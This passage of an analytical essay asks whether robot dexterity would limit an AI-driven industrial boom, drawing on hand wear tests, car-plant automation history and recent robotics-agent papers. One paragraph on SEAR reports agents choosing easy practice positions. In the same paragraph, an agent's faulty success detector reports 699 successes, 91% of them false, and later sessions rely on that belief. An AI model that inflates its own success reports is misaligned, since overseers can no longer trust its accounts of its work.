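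1X goes much further and says its hand removes the "hardware ceiling", leaving data as the only barrier. Its examples include installing a light bulb, using a screwdriver and plugging in a USB-C charger. These demonstrations support premise 2 on capability, but a factory also needs a hand that can still do the same tasks a month later.

### Lifetime tests and factory shifts

A robot that grasps something every ten seconds makes 2,880 grasps in an eight-hour shift, or 720,000 in a year of 250 shifts. Binder's estimate assumes that robots work round the clock, which raises the total to about 3.2 million. Some tasks also bend the fingers several times for each grasp, such as turning a nut. This is how long Honda's 450,000 test cycles, and the 2 million that 1X reports for its wrist joints, would last:

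| Use | Cycles per year | 450,000 cycles | 2 million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle every 10 seconds, one shift a day | 0.72 million | 7.5 months | 2.8 years |
| One cycle every 10 seconds, round the clock | 3.2 million | 7 weeks | 7.6 months |
| Five cycles every 10 seconds, round the clock | 15.8 million | 10 days | 6.6 weeks |

The true lifetimes may be longer than these figures, since both companies report that their hardware exceeded them. They may also be shorter in a factory, where there is metal dust and oil and the fingers hit things at awkward angles. 1X says its wrist tests used high loads, but it gives only "millions" of cycles for the fingers, and a finger that bends freely in a test rig wears much less than one that squeezes a drill.

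A short lifetime matters less if the hand is cheap. At Binder's wage of $30 an hour, a person who makes 360 grasps an hour costs about 8.3 cents per grasp. To match that, a $50,000 hand would have to last 600,000 grasps, but a $3,000 hand would need to last only 36,000, or about four days of continuous work. These figures leave out the cost of the rest of the robot and the time lost in changing hands. A cheap hand that wears out every couple of months could therefore save money, while an expensive one with the same lifetime would cost more than the worker it replaced.

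Prices are already falling. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* describes CRAFT, a tendon-driven research hand with 15 driven joints that costs about $600 and can pick up a raspberry without crushing it. The article predicts that good, dexterous hands will cost a few thousand dollars within five years. That price seems plausible, since several laboratories have built hands that cheaply. It is less certain that such hands will also be strong and durable, and the article lists reliability as an unsolved problem.

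In an industrial explosion, some of the growing production would also have to go to replacing short-lived hands. If each hand lasted seven weeks, a million two-handed robots would need about 15 million replacement hands a year. By comparison, 1X's announced production capacity for 2026 is 10,000 robots.

### What AI could design and what needs testing

Some of these limits are design problems that software can already work on. In *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026), researchers used more than four million frames of people handling everyday objects to decide where a two-fingered hand's joints should go. Their program adjusted the lengths of the finger segments and the directions of the joints, along with the joint angles at each moment, to minimise:

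total penalty = fingertip error + jerky movement + overlong segments + collisions

(Each of the last three terms has a weight.) The program evaluated each design using the same simple control method that the finished hand would use, so it didn't have to train a new policy for each one.

The best hand had six degrees of freedom and followed the human thumb and index fingertips with an average error of 0.24 mm. With five, the error was 2.84 mm. The XHand, a commercial hand, also had six, but its error was 7.40 mm, so the arrangement of the joints matters as well as their number. The comparison favours the new hand because the program optimised it for these movements, while the XHand's designers had other aims too.

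The researchers also generated simpler hands for single tasks, in which one motor moves two joints through a mechanical linkage. The linkage cut a three-motor hand's error in inserting a key from 2.93 mm to 1.10 mm, but gave no benefit for twisting off a lid. A trained network that suggested starting designs found a good design in about 30 minutes, while a standard search hadn't matched it after five hours.

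This is good evidence for premise 3, because better AI could run such searches over whole hands, including gear ratios and tendon routes. But the program accounted only for the positions of two fingertips, and ignored forces, friction and the shape of the object. The 3D-printed joints could wear or break, so the hands weren't strong enough for heavy work. *PACT* (2026), a later paper on automated hand design, notes that earlier work of this kind had not shown that a robot could learn tasks by imitation with the manufactured hand, apart from one study that changed only the fingertip covers.

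A computer can't solve materials problems in the same way. Stronger magnets or better cooling would allow smaller motors, and a tougher fibre would make tendons last longer. AI might suggest promising candidates, but like the artificial skin discussed earlier, they would need wear tests. Daxo Robotics is developing a more radical option, a soft hand with no rigid bones. Such hands can withstand rougher treatment than most, according to *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, but they are currently harder to manufacture.

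At one bend per second, a test of 2 million bends takes 23 days, and a test of the 15.8 million bends in a hard year of factory work takes six months. Running the test faster heats the joints and may cause failures that wouldn't happen in normal use. By the statistical rule used earlier for car crashes, about 300 hands would have to finish the six-month test without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% fail within that year of work. At $3,000 each, the hands would cost $900,000, a small sum for a large company.

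The time matters more than the money, because five rounds of these six-month tests, run in sequence, would take two and a half years. Engineers can save some time by testing several designs at once and stopping when a part shows early signs of wear, which AI would probably be good at spotting. If existing materials are good enough, this suggests a delay of a few years at most, much of which could overlap with building the factories. If a lasting hand needs a new kind of artificial muscle or a skin that repairs itself, there is no comparable basis for estimating the delay.

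## What factory work demands of a robot

According to premise 4, factories can avoid many of the problems with robot hands by giving robots easier work. Car plants are a good test of this claim because carmakers have been trying to automate them for over a century.

### Making the work easier

The simplest aid is a fixture, a frame or clamp that holds a part in a known position, so the robot doesn't have to search for the part or steady it with a second hand. Engineers can also bolt a tool to the arm, as Binder suggests. If the tool is a screwdriver fed with screws through a tube, the robot never has to pick one up. Plastic tabs that snap into place can replace the screws, so the robot only has to push. Suction cups can lift boxes and flat panels without fingers. A tray with a moulded slot for each part delivers the parts the right way up.

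Each of these changes leaves some work for somebody else. A person or another machine has to fill the trays and load the fixtures, and parts that snap together can be hard to take apart for repair.

Redesign can remove nearly all the handwork when the parts are rigid and identical. In *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, Jürgens describes a Ford line that began making engines in Cleveland in 1951. The line was nearly 400 metres long, and it moved engine blocks from one machine to the next, carrying out hundreds of operations on each. One supervisor and two maintenance workers ran it without AI.

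Sometimes the best redesign is to drop a step. At BMW's new battery plant in South Carolina, machines put battery cells directly into the housing instead of building them into modules first, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*. Hyundai avoids driving new cars to the testing area by using robots that need no hands. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that flat, wheeled robots at Hyundai's plant in Georgia slide under the finished cars and carry them there.

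### What people still do in a car plant

By about 1990 carmakers had automated most of the work except final assembly, where the painted body receives its engine, wiring, seats and everything else. Jürgens gives these shares of production steps done by machines:

| Area | Japan, most automated lines (1993) | Volkswagen, Wolfsburg (1991) | US average (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing metal panels | 94% | 95% | – |
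| Welding the body | 91% | 80% | 94% |
| Painting | 51% | 80% | 59% |
| Final assembly | 10% | 33% | 1.5% |

The automated share of final assembly has hardly changed since. At Volkswagen's Wolfsburg plant, it was still about a third in the 2010s. Werner Geiger, a consultant quoted in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*, puts it at 20% to 35% in Western Europe today. An executive at an automation company told Assembly Magazine it was only 5%, so the estimates clearly depend on what people count.

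The steps that machines already do include joining the body to the powertrain and fitting windows, wheels and seats. These parts are heavy and mostly rigid, go in the same place on every car of a model, and are easy for a machine to reach.

The wiring harness is a floppy bundle of cables that branches through the whole car. A worker carries it into the cabin, feeds the branches through holes in the body, presses in the clips and pushes each connector until it clicks. The bundle hangs differently every time, the worker's hands often hide the connector, and a car with heated seats needs different cables from one without. Carpets and soft trim cause similar trouble because they stretch and wrinkle. Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner calls the harness and the cabin the "final frontier" of car automation.

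Some inspection also depends on touch. Michigan Public (2019) reported that robots tested the welds at a Volvo plant, but people ran their hands over the metal to feel for flaws.

The number of hours worked per car shows how much difference this makes. Between 1926 and 2008, the labour needed to make an engine at Ford's US plants fell from 16 hours to 4.3. Welding and assembling the rest of the car took 33 hours in 1926, and the 2008 benchmark was still 24.3. (Cars also became far more complicated, so the workers did achieve more in those hours.)

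Not all of the two-thirds or more of assembly work still done by hand needs human dexterity. Many European plants already have more capacity than they can use, so their owners see little reason to buy more robots. BMW's new plant in Debrecen assembles cars entirely by hand, and a Toyota assembly hall redesigned in 2018 has only one robot, though both companies could have automated more. Parts are also harder for machines to handle than they need to be. ABB's *Why robots are focusing on final assembly processes* explains that engineers assumed final assembly was practically impossible to automate, so they never designed the parts for it. Pacheco's firm expects at least one carmaker to have a fully automated assembly line before 2030.

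But the percentages also omit some handwork, because they usually cover only the main production steps and not maintenance or the supply of materials. A shop where robots make every weld can still employ many people to put parts in front of them.

### Three attempts that went wrong

Volkswagen made the most ambitious early attempt to automate car assembly in the 1980s, in Hall 54 of its Wolfsburg plant. Most cars passed through long rows of linked machines, each built for a particular job. The machines often broke down and couldn't handle the growing number of models and options. The hall missed its productivity and cost targets, and Volkswagen abandoned the concept in 1997. Toyota tried to automate assembly at its Tahara plant around the same time, judged the result a failure and removed the equipment.

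Tesla repeated the mistake with its Model 3. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Musk blamed excessive automation for part of the company's months of "production hell". According to Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018), the company brought back some manual work on the battery module line, in the system that moved materials, and in two steps of general assembly, but kept the machines that fitted seats, wheels and instrument panels.

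One of Tesla's failures illustrates premise 4 almost perfectly. A robot had to pick up fluffy fibreglass mats and lay them on the battery pack to reduce noise. It often missed the mat or put it in the wrong place, which stopped the line. Live Science's *Elon Musk Ditched His 'Flufferbot.' No, It's Not What You Think* reports that the team then tested a car without the mat and found that it sounded about the same. Tesla got rid of both the mat and the robot. An AI that could do an engineer's desk work might have suggested that test before anyone built the robot.

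Hall 54 failed for a different reason, its inflexible machinery, and strong AI would help with that even more. Robots made up only about 2.5% of its automated equipment, and the rest was mostly rigid machinery that engineers had to rebuild for a new model. An AI-controlled arm could look up which car was coming and change its movements. Jürgens thinks growing variety is the main reason productivity in car plants has risen so slowly since the 1970s.

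An industrial explosion would also need much less variety. Binder expects its output to be mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, and industrial robots don't need the cosmetic options that consumer products offer. Boston Dynamics has already designed its Atlas humanoid so that its left and right arms are interchangeable, and so are its legs. Figure has removed a circuit board and moving cables from its robots' wrists to improve reliability. Having no loose cables should also make the wrists easier for a robot to assemble.

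### How errors add up

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time sounds reliable until it has to do many things in a row. If a job has 100 steps and each works independently, the chance of finishing without an error is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

For a 100-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.99% of the time. The robot that Ma and colleagues trained to plug in connectors and mesh gears succeeded in 95% of its attempts. At that rate, it would complete 20 such insertions in a row only about 36% of the time.

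The same calculation applies to stoppages. If 100 linked stations are each out of action 1% of the time, with no stock of parts between them, the line runs only 37% of the time. Geiger warns that one failed automatic station can hold up large parts of a line and the people working on it. Factories can reduce these delays by keeping small stocks between stations or running several lines in parallel.

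Error recovery makes the sum much less frightening. People drop screws and miss sockets all the time, but they notice and try again. Suppose a robot fails at 1% of steps, gets one more try whenever it notices a failure, and does no damage in the meantime. The result for a 100-step job depends on how many failures it notices:

| Failures the robot notices and retries | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
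|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| All | 99% |

A robot with fairly unreliable hands can still work quite reliably if it can tell when something has gone wrong. Better cognition should help most here. An AI could compare the camera image with the plan, notice that a clip hasn't closed and decide what to do. It would still need sensors that can detect the fault. A connector that looks seated but never clicked might pass every camera check and fail in use. Retrying also works poorly when the first attempt damages the part, as with a crossed thread, or when the cause of the first failure is still present.

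### Robots at work in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented humanoid deployment took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes Figure 02 robots taking sheet-metal parts from racks and placing them on a fixture for ordinary industrial robots to weld. A Figure 02 had about two seconds to place the parts to within 5 mm. Two of them did the work over 11 months, according to Assembly Magazine (2025).

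Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, they averaged about one cycle every 150 seconds, compared with a required time of 84. The hours may include waiting for the line, so the robots didn't necessarily miss the target. Figure also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human interventions in a shift, but it hasn't published the results for either target. At the required speed, a 99% success rate would still mean about four failed cycles in a ten-hour shift.

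Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives more encouraging figures, all from the companies involved. They are set beside the other deployments here:

| Robot and job | Speed | Work done | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading metal parts at BMW | Target of 84 s per cycle | Over 1,250 hours | Targets only |
| Figure 03, putting car parts in order at BMW | Slower than a person | – | – |
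| PIABOT G2, electronics factory | – | 2,283 tasks in 8 hours | No errors |
| PIABOT G2, tapping holes in seat-belt parts | 12.9 s at best; a worker took 18 s | – | – |
| Aitu, separating pieces of fabric | 20–30% of a worker's efficiency | Trials at several clothing makers | 97%, for one type of fabric |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch, unloading boxes | About 800,000 boxes a week for the whole fleet | Over 50 million boxes | – |

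The G2's perfect shift is good evidence of reliability, but weaker than it seems. By the statistical rule used for driverless cars, 2,283 tasks without an error show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than about once in 760 tasks. Showing a 99.99% success rate would take about 30,000 tasks without an error, or about 13 such shifts. The shift was also a single trial that the company chose to report.

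Aitu's robot took ten seconds just to move a piece of cloth to the table, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also needs different hands for different steps. Aitu still estimates that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, because clothing factories can't find enough workers.

The same report gives a reason to be suspicious when intervention figures are missing. Its reporter visited a Zeekr car factory and found that the humanoids had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers had repeatedly turned down visits, most often saying that their robots were also back in the laboratory for adjustment. BYD nevertheless plans to put more than 20,000 humanoids in its factories in 2026.

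Specialised machines have done far more work. Stretch has a wheeled base, one arm and a suction gripper, and does little except move boxes. Based on the weekly total in Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026), Stretch robots unload more boxes per day than the number of parts Figure's robots loaded in their entire pilot. The Stretch total covers a whole fleet, so this doesn't compare individual robots. Robots at a postal centre in Guangzhou sort up to 1,200 parcels an hour, or one every three seconds, according to Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026).

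Most of the humanoids' jobs are also fairly undemanding. Scientific American reports that Agility's Digit carries warehouse totes and that UBTECH's Walker S2 lifts and carries loads. Hyundai and Mercedes-Benz plan to start their humanoids on sorting or handling parts. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Ben Armstrong of MIT called humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" and said that simpler equipment can often do such work.

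That criticism supports premise 4, because if simple machines can sort and carry parts, a factory doesn't need to wait for good humanoids. But none of these deployments shows a robot doing the hard parts of final assembly. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, says humanoids can do individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people. Lou expects that between 2028 and 2030 companies will begin using them on a larger scale for several coordinated tasks.

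### Maintenance and repair

Maintenance is harder to redesign than production because nobody knows in advance what will break. A production robot might fit the same pump 500 times a day, while a repairer might have to reach behind that pump, find a leaking hose by feel and undo a bolt that has rusted solid.

Automation has also increased the share of this work. In Volkswagen's body shop at Wolfsburg, the share of employees who worked with machines rose from 39% in 1978 to 67% in 2015. By 2015, roughly a third of these workers fed parts to machines, another third monitored and adjusted them, and most of the rest did skilled jobs such as maintenance.

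Strong AI should be very useful for diagnosing machine faults. 潮新闻 points out that experienced workers in a chemical plant can tell what a vibration or noise means, knowledge that robots don't yet have. An AI with microphones and access to the records of every similar machine could probably learn to do this, perhaps better than people, but someone would still have to change the part.

Engineers can make repairs easier by building robots from a few large modules. Boston Dynamics can replace a whole Atlas limb and then repair it on a bench. Atlas also changes its own batteries, so it can run around the clock. If labour were scarce and parts were cheap, a factory could scrap a broken module instead of repairing it. But this works only for robots designed this way. The forearm is likely to cause the most trouble. It packs motors, electronics and heat into a small space, and it failed more often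 than any other part of Figure's robot at BMW.

Fast growth would help a little. If the number of machines doubled every year, about half would always be less than a year old, so fewer would be wearing out. But someone would have to install the new ones. Connecting pipes and cables in a half-built factory is varied work in awkward places, much like fitting a wiring harness, and the amount of it would double each year.

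### How much dexterity the first factories need

A largely automated factory could start with robots much less dexterous than people. They would have to take parts from trays, place them in fixtures to within a few millimetres, push connectors together with some sense of force, and notice and correct most of their mistakes. Robots can already do each of these things in at least some settings. They wouldn't need to turn objects within one hand or cope with a jumbled toolbox, because engineers could design the factory to avoid those tasks.

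People would still install and repair machines, route cables, fit soft materials and clear jams that the robots couldn't. An AI could direct these workers, so many wouldn't need years of training.

The number of people needed matters more than whether there are any. Volkswagen's workforce in 2015 gives a rough idea of the starting point. Suppose AI and fairly simple robots took over everything except manual production work and the skilled machine jobs, including maintenance. About 40% of the jobs in the highly automated body shop would remain, and about 76% of those in final assembly. Using Binder's method, and assuming that the people freed from other jobs could all move into these, this is how far output could grow before the factory needed more workers:

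| Share of work still done by people | Possible growth in output | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 76% (Volkswagen's final assembly) | 1.3-fold | 5 months |
| 40% (Volkswagen's body shop) | 2.5-fold | 16 months |
| 5% (Binder's example) | 20-fold | 4.3 years |

Hiring workers from outside the factories would extend these times. A plant designed from scratch to build a few models of robot should also need far less handwork than one that builds cars to order. Ford's three-person engine line shows how much redesign can reduce handwork when the parts are rigid, but no carmaker has come close to that in final assembly, so the 5% figure remains a guess. If engineers could reach it, dexterous robots could arrive four years after the boom began without delaying it. The factories would start running short of workers in the second year if engineers got no further than today's body shops.

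## How much AI researchers could speed up robotics

If factories could run short of workers in the second year of a boom, it matters a lot how much robots could improve by then. AI would speed up some parts of robotics research far more than others, so AI researchers might not supply the missing data and hardware as soon as premise 3 assumes.

Inventing learning algorithms, writing control code, building simulators and designing parts on a screen are mostly thinking. A company with a million AIs doing this work might get through a year of it in days. But recording demonstrations, building prototypes, running wear tests and trying robots out in real workplaces all take time in the physical world, and a lifetime test for a robot finger takes just as long however capable the engineers are.

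Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If *p* is the share of a project that takes physical time, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as people, then:

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p) / s)

Suppose a project takes ten months, with four months of physical waiting and six of thinking. Infinitely fast thinking removes the six months but leaves the four, so the project gets 10 / 4 = 2.5 times faster at most. AI that thinks only ten times as fast as people would already achieve most of that gain:

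| Physical share of the project | Speed-up if AI thinks 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI thinks infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |

The 40% is only an illustration, and the real share must vary a lot. A better way to train simulated walking might need almost no physical time, while wear tests could take up most of the time needed to develop an artificial skin. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some technologies might not speed up until the industrial explosion is under way, because researchers would lack the physical infrastructure for their experiments.

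### How much of the thinking AI already does

In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the scoring functions used to train simulated robots, and they worked as well as or better than human-written ones on 15 of 20 dexterity tasks. But writing scoring functions is only one step of a research project.

AI agents now run whole experiments. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent edited the training code for a simulated four-legged robot, ran experiments on four GPUs and used the results to decide what to try next. Much of its work was ordinary engineering, such as dealing with a simulator that had trouble starting.

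Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, went further and gave coding agents eight real two-armed robot stations. People first recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, and assessed the agents' programs for resetting the scene and judging each attempt. After that, the agents worked without human help. They read research papers, rewrote the training code, tested the results on the robots and copied each other's best ideas. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into a pin box and cutting a zip tie, although the robot could retry up to eight times within an attempt. (Goldberg, who estimated the 100,000-year data gap, co-wrote the paper.)

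On the pin task, the agents reached a 100% success rate sooner than a leading method that keeps a person involved. This is good evidence for premise 3, though it covers only one task. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, Claude programmed the robot far faster than people had, which also supports the premise.

The gains are smaller in some ordinary engineering jobs. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day trial at a small company that programs industrial robots in specialised languages. The AI agent made the engineers no more productive, except on a task that required very repetitive code. Results improved as the engineers learned to use the agent, so the short trial probably understates the benefit.

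Current AI is also poor at mechanical design. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of AI model and software on robotics engineering tasks in simulation. The models had fairly similar scores for training policies, but all nine that were compared on designing a wheeled base to carry any of three robot arms got zero credit for the margin against tipping over with the worst-case arm. The policies they trained were also fragile. When the final test included disturbances the agents hadn't seen, success fell 19 points below their own development results on one set of tasks and 41 points on another.

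These are mostly failures of thinking. An AI that could do all desk work would have to be as good at mechanical design as a human engineer, so the failures show that AI cannot yet do all desk work. They are not much evidence that premise 3 would fail once it could.

### Shrinking the physical part

Even a crude simulation can replace many physical trials. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), an agent built a rough simulation of a robot's workspace from a photograph and practised there on tasks it made up. It then made a few attempts on the real robot. After each one, it replayed the attempt in simulation, corrected the simulator if the result looked different, and tested several possible fixes to its code before using the robot again.

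With only 10 minutes of robot time per task, the system succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates. The best alternative method succeeded in three. The simulated towel was only a coarse approximation, but it helped the agent decide which repairs to try. This is strong evidence that AI can reduce physical trials for short tasks, where a failure is obvious within a minute or so, but the approach doesn't help predict whether a robot's finger will break after six months.

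Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that an AI can rehearse in a simulation it has created, but can't learn anything new about the world that way. SimEX is consistent with this, because the agent got its new information from real attempts and used simulation to get more out of each one.

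Running robots in parallel also saves time, but less than proportionally. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, learning became only about 2.5 times faster. The time needed to learn to push a T-shaped block into position fell from about five hours to two, and the time for the pins fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The gain was limited partly because robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code and caught up on each other's work. Faster AI should recover some of that time.

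Better judgement about which experiments to run could save even more. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents practised each of five tasks on a real robot for up to 12 hours. The agents had to reset the scene themselves, and they tended to choose easy starting positions. Only 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice attempts with the T-shaped block required turning it more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes that a person set up. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs passed all ten of its tests.

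The best agent at writing such programs, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 70% overall. (GPT-6 Astra scored 41% this way but 88% when it controlled the robot live, which is evidence for premise 1 rather than premise 3.)

Bad judgement can also waste practice long after the original mistake. In one of the simulated runs, an agent wrote a faulty program for detecting success. The program later reported 699 successes, of which 91% were false, and most of those attempts ended without another try at the grasp. The agent had saved its mistaken belief as a fact, so every later session relied on it. A more intelligent AI would presumably check its measurements and practise the hard cases, learning more from the same hours of robot time.

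Some skills need little time on a physical robot, even without a simulator. Fable 5.1 took 2.5 hours to teach a 22-jointed robot hand to type random digits on a number pad at over five keys per second. The hand then typed the first 100 digits of π three times with one wrong digit in total. However, typing is a narrow skill with instant feedback, and practice on the two-armed robot wore through its gripper pads.

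These savings change the ten-month example a great deal. Suppose three of the four physical months go on robot trials and one on a wear test:

- Simulation and better choice of experiments halve the trials, from 3 months to 1.5.
- Eight times as many robots make the remaining trials 2.5 times as fast, as in ENPIRE, which takes them to 0.6 months.
- The wear test still takes 1 month.

With infinitely fast thinking, the project now takes 1.6 months, so the speed-up is 10 / 1.6 ≈ 6 instead of 2.5. Removing the trials altogether would raise the speed-up only to 10, because the wear test would still take a month.

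### Recording a million hours

The earlier estimate of how long robots would take to record a million hours left out pauses for training. This table includes them, again assuming that each robot works 20 hours a day and costs $30,000:

| | 1,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the robots | $30 million | $3 billion |
| Hours recorded by each robot | 1,000 | 10 |
| Recording time | 50 days | Half a day |
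| Total time with five rounds of recording, each followed by a week of training | 85 days | 35.5 days |

The last row matters because developers would not want to record everything at once. They would train a policy on the first batch, find out where it failed and record more of the data it lacked. With pauses for training and testing, a fleet 100 times as large finishes only 2.4 times as fast. The larger fleet could record far more data in the same period, but 100 times the data is fewer than seven doublings, and each doubling might add only about the same amount of skill, as in EgoScale.

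Building the larger fleet could take much longer than using it. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree shipped just over 5,000 humanoids in 2025, and Figure and 1X have each opened factories that can make about 10,000 robots a year. One such factory would need about ten years to make 100,000 robots.

Simple arms are easier to get. Levine told Patel that he used a $400,000 research robot in 2014, and that the arms Physical Intelligence now uses cost about $3,000 each. At that price, the arms for 1,000 two-armed robots would cost about $6 million. So a large company could record a million hours within a few months of deciding to, if it had enough varied work for the robots.

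### What the forecasts assume

Several well-known forecasts seem to contradict each other, but they concern different milestones and only some of them assume strong AI:

| Forecaster | Timing | Milestone | Assumes strong AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, September 2025 | More than ten years | First profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | No |
| Jensen Huang, March 2025 | "A few" years | Capable general-purpose humanoids | No |
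| Levine, 2025 | Median of five years | Robots that can run a household by themselves | No |
| Cotra, 2026 | More likely than not within ten years | AI and robots that can sustain themselves without people | Expects large gains in AI along the way |
| Lee, 2026 | Under 10% within 20 years | The same | No |
| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | No date for dexterity | Robot factories that need no human labour | Yes |
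| Binder, 2026 | No date, but most of the engineering fits within a build-out of several years | Automation of physical production | Yes |

Besides the lack of touch data, Brooks bases his pessimism on history. Researchers have worked on robot manipulation for over 65 years, and a computer-controlled arm at MIT was stacking blocks by 1961. Yet Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids that can replace people at any manual job within decades. This history shows that the problem is hard for human researchers, but it is weaker evidence of how long a huge number of AI researchers would take. His point about how long fingers last is stronger, because testing it takes physical trials, which AI can't speed up just by thinking faster.

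Huang runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sells hardware for training robots. Scientific American quotes him calling the problem "a few-years-away problem" but gives no argument for the estimate.

Levine also has a commercial interest, but he gives reasons. Once robots are useful enough to sell, they can collect experience on the job and improve from it. He expects household robots to avoid some of the delay that Waymo faced, because a robot that makes a mistake with the laundry can usually fix it and learn something, while a mistake on the road may kill someone. Language models can also now supply common sense that driverless cars lacked in 2009. He thinks the remaining research needs a new combination of known ideas more than a profoundly new idea, but he says his timing depends on some luck. When Patel asked what share of all physical work robots would do in five years, Levine wouldn't give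 a figure.

None of these three forecasts says how long dexterity would take after AI had solved cognition. A very rough conversion is possible by treating each forecast as an amount of research at today's pace and dividing it by the speed-ups from the ten-month example:

| Research left at today's pace | 2.5 times as fast | 6 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (the minimum on Brooks's view) | 4 years | 1.7 years |
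| 5 years (Levine's median) | 2 years | 10 months |

These figures could easily be too low. Brooks said even minimal dexterity would take more than ten years, and a problem that needs a new material might involve far more than 40% physical waiting. The figures could also be too high, because some of the research will be finished before AI can do all desk work. But the conversion shows that someone could accept Brooks's pessimism about today's methods and still expect a delay of only a few years once AI took over the research.

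Lee comes closest to forecasting a long delay after cognition is solved. In their debate, Cotra recalls him writing that AI might well have the necessary mental abilities within ten years but would lack enough bodies. But much of the delay he expects is manufacturing time. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with every human physical ability to 100 million or more affordable ones, and that period would begin only after engineers had solved dexterity.

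Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. They base this on Goldman Sachs figures for the falling cost of robots. Robots can get cheaper without becoming more dexterous, so the estimate doesn't show when they will become dexterous.

AI could also do much of this research before it can do every desk job. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* pointed out that better simulators mainly require programming and physics, which AI may master long before everything else. In ENPIRE and SimEX, AI already does useful robotics research, although it can't yet do every desk job. Any problem such systems solve before AI cognition is solved shortens the delay between that point and general-purpose dexterity.
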